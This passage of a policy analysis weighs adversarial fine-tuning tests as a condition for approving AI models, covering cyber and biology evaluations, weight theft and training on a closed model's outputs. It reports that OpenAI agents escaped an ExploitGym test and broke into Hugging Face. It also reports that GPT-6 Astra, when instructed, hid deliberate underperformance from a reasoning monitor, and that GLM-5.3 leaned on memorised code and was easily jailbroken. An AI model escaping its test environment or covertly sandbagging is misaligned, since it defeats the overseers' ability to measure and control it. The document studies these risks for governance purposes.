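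AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and says its set-up probably underestimates them slightly. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it for hacking, so the gap for a determined attacker is probably shorter than the one AISI measured.

AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its finding whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models had made in April 2026. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Within five months, an open model, GLM-5.3, came close. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself in Anthropic's tests. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.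 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the American and Japanese results support the same conclusion.

Even a careful assessment can be out of date when it is published. On 2 October, Japan's institute reported that advanced exploit-writing skill had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month. The institute recognised the problem, tested the newer model and published very different results four weeks later, as 日本時事新聞 reports. For hacking, test results seem to remain a good guide to what the public can do for a few months at most. There is much less evidence about how quickly they go out of date in biology.

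### From benchmark to real work

Even a correct and current score would only measure performance on a test. The best evidence on how far this differs from practical help comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble steps in producing a virus. The researchers randomly chose which novices could use AI models and which had only the internet.

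Access to the AI models made no significant difference. About 5.2% of people with access completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. By then, models were outscoring experts on written biology questions, as gpt-oss did on Gryphon. A model can therefore score high even when q₁ − q₀ is small, because a novice also needs manual skill, patience and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

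But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the researchers detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

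The trial's models also date from mid-2025, like gpt-oss, and more recent ones are much stronger. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from AI models at the time of OpenAI's test, but weak evidence about the models an approving body would now have to judge.

In hacking, test results should be closer to real misuse because the model can do the work itself. Japan's institute points out that its testers ran the submitted code and observed what it did, so a success means the model wrote a working exploit, not just a plausible description of one. However, they ran it against V8 alone. An attacker would also have to get through a real browser's other protections, including a sandbox that confines a compromised part.

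The flaws were also already public, so GLM-5.3 might have seen explanations or finished exploits during training. Tests by the security company Irregular show that this is a realistic concern. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts the company examined. It sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what the model had already found. The model would not have this help with unfamiliar software.

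Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on longer exercises, which resemble real attacks more closely. In these 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when something failed. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Kimi K3's results show that a single benchmark can be misleading. The model never achieved full control of the target on ExploitBench, but when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated corporate network, it completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no active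 defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

At least one test has also led to a real break-in by accident. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym test in the summer of 2026 and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. One incident with a closed developer's models isn't enough to estimate how often a given score leads to a real break-in, but it shows that some models can use the skill that ExploitGym measures against a real company.

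### What people have done with released models

Counting altered models gives only a hint of how many people might misuse them. One version of the GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face lists 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory. These are only the versions that people chose to publish and link to the original, and a criminal group would have no reason to list its own. Le Fil IA (2026), a French site that publishes machine-written news summaries, mentions that versions without safeguards were already circulating in September but gives no number.

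Many attackers would not need an altered version. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, and Irregular's testers met no refusals. CAISI had found that the older GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak, but helped with exploit development when nobody stated a harmful purpose. For models like these, the half of the fine-tuning test that removes refusals measures how easily attackers can remove safeguards that barely hinder them.

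Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Japan's institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks would cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or $17 per task. AISI estimated the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network at about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models that performed similarly.

GLM-5.3 is capable and cheap, and its safeguards are weak. Yet as of 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

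Three weeks later, Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But a disclosure means that someone has found a flaw and reported it, often so that others can fix it. A rise in disclosures could come from defenders using AI as easily as from attackers, and it does not show whether the models involved were open or closed. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warns that the industry has been losing money to hackers for too long to be a good indicator.

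The lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence in the other direction. When criminals use a closed model, the developer can notice and publish a report, as Anthropic has done several times. When they run a model on their own machines, nobody keeps such records, and the victim can't see what software planned the break-in. If investigators could trace one in ten attacks that used a particular open model back to it, there would be a 59% chance that five such attacks had left no public trace of the model's role. The public record therefore contains more misuse of closed models than of open ones, whatever the true proportions.

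Some misuse has come to light. The Japanese institute mentions reports that attackers installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, but does not say that they fine-tuned it. The clearest cases involving fine-tuned models concern sexual abuse images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has documented since 2023 how offenders fine-tune open image generators to produce them. The images themselves are the harm, so the offender needs no laboratory and does not have to get past a network's defenses. Biological and hacking attacks involve more steps that can fail.

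Those extra steps also make it hard to know which skill to test. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most cybercrime, but that a privately run AI agent could change cybercrime a great deal by helping with many tasks at once, such as breaking in, staying hidden and spreading through a victim's network. If he is right, a model with unremarkable scores on every benchmark might be more useful to criminals than one that excels at writing exploits. A fine-tuning test that maximises one score could fail to detect that risk.

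### Defences

Defenders can use the same models, and they often get the strongest ones first. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If they fix a flaw before an equally capable open model appears, attackers can't use that model to exploit it. AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months between the closed model's release and the open one's, and fixing flaws takes time. Lambert cites an October Wall Street Journal report that security incident responders were under strain.

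Test results could help companies decide which flaws to fix first. Japan's institute suggests that when a model writes a working exploit for a known flaw, companies should check whether they use the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it and whether they have installed the fix. It also warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to write a working exploit, since an attacker might give the same model better tools or instructions. The institute has not yet tested whether companies would set better priorities this way.

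## Does the test matter if the weights stay closed?

Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The models most likely to come up for approval after a halt are stronger than these, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models. Outsiders can't download and retrain such a model, so a body that tests for this may be measuring a danger that never arises.

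### The case against testing closed models this way

Someone who can only send requests to a closed model has to trick it with a jailbreak or split a harmful task into pieces that look innocent. Neither method teaches the model anything. Wallace and colleagues relied on this in the gpt-oss test, where they used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper bound on what attackers could get out of the ordinary o3. Roughly,

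best score through the service ≤ helpful-only score ≤ C∗(M, B).

Only someone who can train the model can turn the helpful-only version into the adversarially fine-tuned one. If nobody outside the company can train it, evaluators could test just the helpful-only model and skip adversarial fine-tuning, the expensive half of the test.

The developer of a closed model can also keep an attacker well below the helpful-only score. It can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, as Casper and colleagues point out. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend two standards. They would judge a closed model as its developer deploys it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it through fine-tuning. A closed model could then be more capable before it crossed the same threshold, if its developer governs itself well.

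A gate based only on the worst case would sometimes block models that are safe in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it in September 2026, with stronger refusals and more monitoring. A gate with its danger threshold at that level would have blocked Astra however well those protections worked. It would also have blocked weaker models that reach the threshold only after training that no outsider could carry out.

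How much this objection counts for depends on how likely the weights are to get out. Let p be the chance that a dangerous group gets to train the model while it is still ahead of what the public can download. Then

expected harm = (1 − p) × harm through the service + p × harm with the weights.

Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance per year of taking the weights, and that open models catch up in six months, which is within the range the UK AI Security Institute found for hacking. Then p, the chance that the weights are stolen before open models catch up, is about 2.5%. If the weights would let attackers do ten times as much harm as the service does, theft accounts for a fifth of the expected harm. At a hundred times as much, it accounts for nearly three-quarters. Nobody knows the actual chance of theft or how much more harm the weights would allow, but a small p is not enough to dismiss the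 worst case.

### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and describes five levels of security against them. The top level should withstand most operations by the most capable states. RAND's researchers expected that reaching this level would take years of investment and help from government security agencies.

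Developers have since tightened their security, partly because of what their own models can do. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted who could access them, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new rules. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists controls against weight theft among the measures that keep the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". Outsiders can't easily tell how strong such controls are. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of its safeguards report and withholds details that might help an attacker.

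The same models also show what the people guarding weights will soon face. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without suggesting how. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. On another test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 programs modelled partly on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, compared with one for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its security does not depend on those programs, which sit inside further layers of protection. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But open models have been trailing closed ones in hacking ability by only months, so thieves may soon have similar help.

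A fine-tuning test can show how useful stolen weights would be to a thief, but it doesn't make theft harder. A group able to steal weights from a leading AI company is probably a state or has a state's support, and could spend far more on training than the seven-figure budget the test assumes. A thief with less money might not need to train anything, since developers keep helpful-only versions of their models for testing and the thief could steal one of those instead.

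### Insiders, governments and trusted customers

Some people are allowed to use a closed model without its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI has a similar programme for security professionals, and warns that stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope create risks even among trusted users. The helpful-only score is a fair estimate of what people with this access can already do.

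A rogue employee who can train the model, or a government that took control of the company, could use the company's own training software, which most outside attackers lack. A full fine-tuning test with a budget to match the company's represents what these attackers could do more realistically than it represented what anyone who downloaded gpt-oss could do.

There is little evidence about how often this might happen. OpenAI includes insiders and state programmes in its analysis of biological threats, but gives no probability for either. It monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools, and the monitor can alert staff to stop a task. But OpenAI built the monitor to catch the model misbehaving, and an employee misusing legitimate access to the training software might look much like a colleague doing ordinary research.

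The approval process could make the weights more likely to leak. If evaluators receive a copy of every candidate model, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, they become another group of insiders who could leak it and another target for thieves. They could reduce this risk by running the test on the developer's own computers.

### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. The customer supplies examples and gets access to the adjusted model, but never receives the weights. Tse and colleagues note that this can override a hosted model's safety training. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. Customers can also weaken the safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

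Fine-tuning services are the clearest exception to the claim that outsiders can't train a closed model, but the developer still has a lot of control. It can inspect the training data, limit the amount of training, test the adjusted model before the customer uses it and cut off the customer's access later. It can also run its usual filters on the adjusted model's answers. Removing refusals through a service may cost only a few dollars, but teaching the model biology or hacking would need much more data, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

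C∗ is therefore too pessimistic here, since it allows for every possible modification. Evaluators could instead sign up as customers and see how dangerous a model they can make before the service stops them. If the result is bad, the developer can fix the filters or stop offering fine-tuning for that model, so the approving body doesn't have to refuse the model.

### Later training by the developer

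A closed model's own developer is best able to make it more dangerous, and may do so without meaning any harm. GLM-5.3 is an example of how much a company can add to an existing base through post-training. Closed models can change as quickly. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra fell below its High level for AI self-improvement, and eleven weeks later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It is unclear whether the two models share a base. If they do, an approval of the base in September, based on its score, would have been out of date by November.

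Developers also specialise models for legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model that the company offers through "trust-based access". OpenAI gave the model its own set of biological risk evaluations, including ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Comparing a specialised model with a general one on the same tests is an easy way to learn how much skill a company adds when it specialises a model for useful biology. An attacker who specialised a model for weapons work might add more skill or less.

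A developer will learn more by retesting every new version than by trying to forecast them all from the first version. AI self-improvement is an exception. Closed weights offer little protection there, because the people who would use the skill work for the company that holds the weights. They can fine-tune the model for AI research whenever they like, with more computing power than any hypothetical attacker. Anyone using an approval requirement to control the pace of AI development would need to know how useful the model could become to these employees, and testing the version on sale would not measure that.

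### A later decision to publish

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, and all the concerns about worst-case capability then apply. Tse and colleagues ask developers to retest when the form of release changes. A test just before publication would be better than one at the original approval, since it could use newer attack methods and cheaper computing.

This works only if somebody has the power to stop publication of the weights and there is a reasonable interval between the two decisions. Moonshot planned only 11 days for Kimi K3. An approving body should treat a model like that as open from the start, even if its weights are closed on the day of the test.

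### Training another model on the outputs

Someone can benefit from a closed model's skill without accessing its weights or getting past its safeguards. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a closed model for help with harmless chemistry and trained open models on its answers. They started with versions of the open models that no longer refused requests, then scored the trained models on eight tasks related to making and using chemical weapons.

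The measure of success was the same formula as the R used for hidden skills, except that the closed model's score without safeguards replaced the true ability. Training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowed the gap between the two models by about 39%. None of the requests sent to Claude was dangerous in itself, so there was no reason for it to refuse them.

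The gain was larger when the closed model was stronger and when there was more training data. Answers about chemistry helped much more than answers about general science or engineering. Training on openly harmful material helped even more, so the closed model's safeguards made some difference.

The 39% figure is a share of a gap between scores on only eight tasks in one field, and the closed model's own instructions might not have worked in a laboratory. An AI model scored the answers. Human specialists in chemical weapons also compared 120 pairs of answers from four of the tasks, and its scores matched their preferences 88% of the time. But when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, it lowered the score for only about half of them. The models tested are also old now. If the gain keeps growing with the strength of the closed model, today's closed models might add more, though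 today's open models also have less left to learn.

The team's check on scoring methods matters for any test of dangerous skill. An older method, which counted how many expected technical terms appeared in an answer, agreed with the specialists 75% of the time. That was barely better than always choosing the longer answer (72%), and the method caught only 10.5% of the planted mistakes. On harmless chemistry, it scored expert-checked published procedures about as low as Llama's attempts and well below Claude's. An evaluator using that method to judge a fine-tuned model could easily mistake a fluent answer for a competent one.

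Through this route, approving a closed model can push an open model past a danger threshold. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on some dangerous task, the closed model scores 80 without its safeguards, and training the open model on the closed model's outputs recovers 40% of the difference. The open model then reaches 50. If the approving body allows a new closed model that would score 95 without safeguards, and the recovered share stays the same, the open model reaches 56. If the danger threshold is 55, the open model has now crossed it, even though nobody misused the closed model in any way its safeguards could detect.

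To find out whether a closed candidate's harmless answers could make an open model more dangerous, evaluators would have to train the best available open model on those answers and then test it. Fine-tuning the candidate itself wouldn't reveal this. Testing the open model would probably cost less than a full test of the candidate, because the open model is usually smaller and evaluators already have its weights.

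### Did the ordinary tests miss something?

Even if no attacker can get the weights, fine-tuning a closed model can show whether ordinary tests underestimate it. An underestimate would mislead a body that uses the score to decide how large the next step should be.

Evaluators can try to catch a model holding back by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system read the reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the second system caught fewer than 11% of the cases, whereas it caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. It caught none of Astra's on a software engineering test. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if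 the model tried to underperform covertly.

Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows that it could hide poor performance, not that it would do so without being told to. The result still weakens one of the main alternatives to fine-tuning. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiments, training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance where watching and questioning the models had failed.

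This kind of check needs only a handful of good answers. If the model's score jumps, the ordinary test missed something and a larger investigation is worth paying for. If it doesn't, the result is some reassurance that the model isn't hiding skill, but it reveals little about what millions of dollars of training could add.

### What developers tested in 2026

Developers mostly used helpful-only models in 2026, or corrected the scores of models that refused. OpenAI did both for Astra. To test whether the model could help a novice with a known biological threat, OpenAI used a version that refused some questions and then counted every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out. The table applies both methods to OpenAI's percentage scores. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two, and the threshold is the expert score that OpenAI uses as a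 guide.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | Refusals left out | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 57.0 | 36.4 |

The treatment of refusals changes the conclusion only for tacit knowledge, where Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. Its uncorrected score is well below the experts' score, but either correction puts it above them. For tests like these, a correction that requires no extra resources provides much of the benefit of testing a helpful-only model.

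Scoring a model only on the questions it answers doesn't measure its ability when it refuses nearly everything. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one model with different safeguards. The variants all scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology test when refused questions were left out, so the safeguards made almost no difference to measured knowledge. On a task about evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, the variants with full safeguards refused every request, so they had no ability score. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%.

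The same work revealed a fault that would not have shown up in a capability score. With the external filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the DNA requests, while previous models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused all of them. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, so an outside group can do useful work on a closed model in less than three weeks without training it.

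OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of Astra for the harder question of whether the model could help experts create new biological threats. It scored slightly higher than the ordinary version at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42), but lower at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Making a model helpful-only can apparently reduce some of its skills, or at least add noise to its scores. The helpful-only version therefore gives only an approximate upper bound on what jailbreaks can achieve, and OpenAI sensibly reports the higher of the two scores.

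Astra stayed below OpenAI's provisional threshold on all four of its current tests for this danger. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A modest gain would have put it over the threshold, and domain fine-tuning might have provided that gain. OpenAI's listed methods include prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model), and it states that fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests did. Astra had already crossed the highest threshold for hacking, so further training could not have changed that result.

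Anthropic similarly used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for some of its tests. Its experts probed that version for help with chemical and biological weapons, and several of the automated scores for known weapons came from it too. Anthropic ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final model. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. Testing an earlier version saves time but misses any skill the model gained afterwards. Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. A helpful-only version fell well short, and the fully trained model refused.

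The evaluators did not train the model for the dangerous task in any of these tests. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss that way with the software it uses for its own reasoning models, so the obstacle is probably not technical. The developers seem to have accepted, at least in practice, that a helpful-only model is close enough to the worst case while they keep the weights closed.

### Matching the test to the route

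That is a reasonable policy for some of the routes and a poor one for others.

| Route | Most useful test | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and trusted customers | Helpful-only model with tools | Monitoring and limits on access |
| Theft by a group with little money | Helpful-only model with tools | Security |
| Theft by a state, or misuse by insiders | Full fine-tuning with a very large budget | Security |
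| Fine-tuning services | Fine-tuning through the service itself | Filters, or closing the service |
| Developer's later training | New tests for each new version | Approval for large post-training runs |
| AI self-improvement inside the company | Full fine-tuning with the developer's budget | Approval for large post-training runs |
| Publication of the weights | Full fine-tuning just before release | A separate decision on release |
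| Training on outputs | Fine-tuning an open model on the outputs | Limits on bulk use |

Theft of the weights by a state is the hardest case to classify. Only a very expensive test could show what the state might do with them, and a bad result would mainly be a reason to guard them better. An approving body with a limited budget would probably do more good by inspecting the developer's security. It could then treat a model with weakly guarded weights as if the developer intended to publish them, which would give developers a reason to improve their security before applying.

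The full test is hard to justify in biology and hacking for a well-guarded model that its developer plans to keep closed, unless the helpful-only score is already near the threshold. In those fields, testing a helpful-only model with good tools, plus a little fine-tuning to check for hidden skill, covers most of what an outsider could do. The full test is easiest to justify for AI self-improvement, the one area of OpenAI's framework in which the company chose not to fine-tune gpt-oss.

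## Should approval depend on the result, and by what rule?

No law seems to make approval of an AI model depend on an adversarial fine-tuning test. Several codes and company policies come close, but they leave open most of the details that would decide whether a model passes.

### What existing texts require

Tse and colleagues use the most direct wording in a framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, where they call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They sort models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model if its risk would stay broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. They stage or restrict the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. The framework contains no attacker budget or passing score for the test. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds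 by "a holistic judgment" of what the model could do, who might misuse it, in what setting, and how well society could cope.

Casper and colleagues also consider such tests necessary for open-weight models, but say no standard procedure exists. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, including training steps, amount of text, computing power and labour. When Casper and colleagues published in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

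The European Union has the most detailed rules. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of the most capable models. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, to bring out a model's abilities. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario being assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reported methods with this duty, also presents fine-tuning as an example rather than a fixed requirement.

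The duty is probably stricter for open models than for closed ones. A developer that tested a planned open release only with prompts would struggle to show that its tests matched what real attackers could do. The developer of a closed model could argue that the relevant attackers can only send it requests, but that argument fails if the scenario includes theft of the model or a rogue employee.

The Code also contains something like an approval condition. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for weak testing and later improvement. But they write the criteria and make the judgement themselves.

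Signing the Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission could presumably use that access to run its own fine-tuning test.

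These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training gpt-oss took about half that, so the best-known test of this kind was run on a model to which the duties might not have applied.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of very large models plan for what others could do with fine-tuned copies. Those duties would have stopped only when someone else fine-tuned a copy with a very large amount of computing, costing more than $10 million, and so became the developer of a new model under the law. The $10 million figure would have worked much like an attacker budget. SB 53, a lighter law that Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the tests. At the federal level, the January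 2025 draft of NIST's guidance on misuse risk advises developers to take account of people who might fine-tune a model or remove its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the release of a model that reaches High capability. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It released the model the following month with stronger protections. A developer can end a halt quickly if it sets its own standard for doing so.

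Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on particular tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make users, or people who steal the models, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the more dangerous capabilities, the argument has to cover stolen or modified weights, and a fine-tuning test could be part of it.

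| Text | Covers closed models? | Binds anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Only for comparison | No |
| European Commission's Code | Yes | Signatories, through the AI Act |
| SB 1047 | Yes | No, vetoed |
| NIST's draft guidance | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes | Company policy |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Company policy |

### When should evaluators have to run the test?

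No prominent organisation seems to support running the full test at every gate for both open and closed models, but there is a case for doing so. A gate determines whether developers may train a successor, and it is useful to know how much more capable extra training could make the current model, whoever holds the weights. Developers also couldn't avoid a universal test by promising to keep the weights secret or by scoring just below a trigger. After several gates, evaluators would have comparable results showing how much fine-tuning usually adds.

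The main objection to the universal rule is that, in biology and hacking, fully testing a well-guarded closed model takes up scarce specialists' time to measure what outsiders mostly cannot do. The rule is easiest to defend for AI self-improvement and for the first few approval decisions after a halt, when evaluators have almost no earlier results to rely on.

Others would require the test only for models whose weights the developer will or may release. Tse's and Casper's teams both call for the test for such models. OpenAI has taken a similar approach, running the full procedure on gpt-oss and lighter tests on the closed models that followed. This focuses the effort on models that outsiders can retrain and that no one can recall after release.

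After a halt, however, the most capable models submitted for approval would probably be closed, so a rule limited to open releases would rarely apply to them. A developer could also skip the test by promising to keep a model closed, then publish the weights a year later. To prevent this, approval would have to lapse when the developer's plans changed.

A third approach is to start with quick tests and fine-tune only when a model comes near the threshold. OpenAI's framework similarly combines quick evaluations that the company can repeat for every model with occasional "deeper dives" to check that the quick ones still work. Signatories of the EU's Code also run light tests at set points during development and investigate further if the results warrant it. Neither document makes adversarial fine-tuning the automatic second stage.

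This saves effort only if evaluators know where to put the trigger. Let T be the score on the cheap test that triggers fine-tuning, and G the most that fine-tuning could add. To catch every model that could reach the danger threshold D, evaluators need

T ≤ D − G.

With a threshold of 60, the trigger could be as high as 55 if G were 5, as for gpt-oss in biology, but no higher than 3 if G were 57, as for Kimi K3 in hacking. Evaluators would also need to run the full test on some models below the trigger, preferably chosen at random, to keep their estimate of G up to date.

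Finally, an approving body could treat the result as one piece of evidence in an overall judgement. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their paper "does not aim to make a final determination" of the risk, which also depends on threat models and available safeguards. Tse and colleagues' "holistic judgment" and Anthropic's "strong argument" are similar approaches.

This flexibility is reasonable because harm depends on more than a model's score. A body that required a fixed passing score could block a model that posed little danger or approve one that was dangerous in a way the test didn't cover.

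But flexibility lets a decision-maker explain away an unwelcome result, especially if the developer is the one deciding. METR ran into this problem when OpenAI would not publish its criteria for gpt-oss. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

The test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so as a reasonable compromise, an approving body could treat a clear failure as binding and a pass as only one of several conditions for approval. For a closed model, it might accept strong security and monitoring in place of a passing score on misuse, but those protections would do much less to limit the developer's own use of the model to speed up AI research.

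### One model, five verdicts

Suppose the danger threshold is 60 on some test. A model scores 5 as released, 48 after anti-refusal training and 57 after further fine-tuning in the dangerous domain. The best existing open-weight model scores 58.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 5 is below 60 | Pass |
| Anti-refusal version | 48 is below 60 | Pass |
| Domain fine-tuned version | 57 is below 60 | Pass |
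| Fine-tuned version plus 5 points for later improvement | 62 is above 60 | Fail |
| Marginal risk only | 57 is below 58 | Pass |

Each rule depends on a different assumption about attackers. Judging the released version makes sense only if nobody can get past its refusals. The anti-refusal score suits attackers who can remove refusals but can't teach the model anything. The approving body uses the domain fine-tuned score if it trusts that the testers found roughly the best result an attacker could achieve. It adds 5 points to that score if it expects attackers to do somewhat better, for example with newer tools or cheaper computing.

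The marginal rule assumes that attackers will use the best open model they can find, so a slightly weaker one adds nothing. It also assumes that evaluators tested both models equally hard, which they did not do in the gpt-oss comparison. Adding the same 5 points to the existing model's score gives 63, which is above the threshold. Nobody can recall that model's weights, so refusing to release the new model would do little to reduce the risk from the existing one.

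The pass at 57 is also uncertain. If the test has 200 questions, chance in the choice of questions typically shifts the score by about 3.5 points. From that error alone, there is about a one in five chance that the fine-tuned model's true score is 60 or more. To be 95% confident that a model scoring 57 had a true score below 60, an approving body would need a test of about 740 questions.

None of these rules yet accounts for the fact that a gate approves the next model. Let Ĉ again be the best score the testers reach, a the allowance for later improvement of the current model, and g the amount by which the next step in training is likely to raise the score. The body should approve the step only if

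Ĉ + a + g < D.

In the example, 57 + 5 is already over 60, so even a tiny step would fail. If the model's best fine-tuned score had been 48, there would be 7 points to spare. Based on the trend in Dombrowski and colleagues' biology results, that margin would allow roughly a fourfold increase in model size, though a cautious body would allow less.

### Absolute and marginal thresholds

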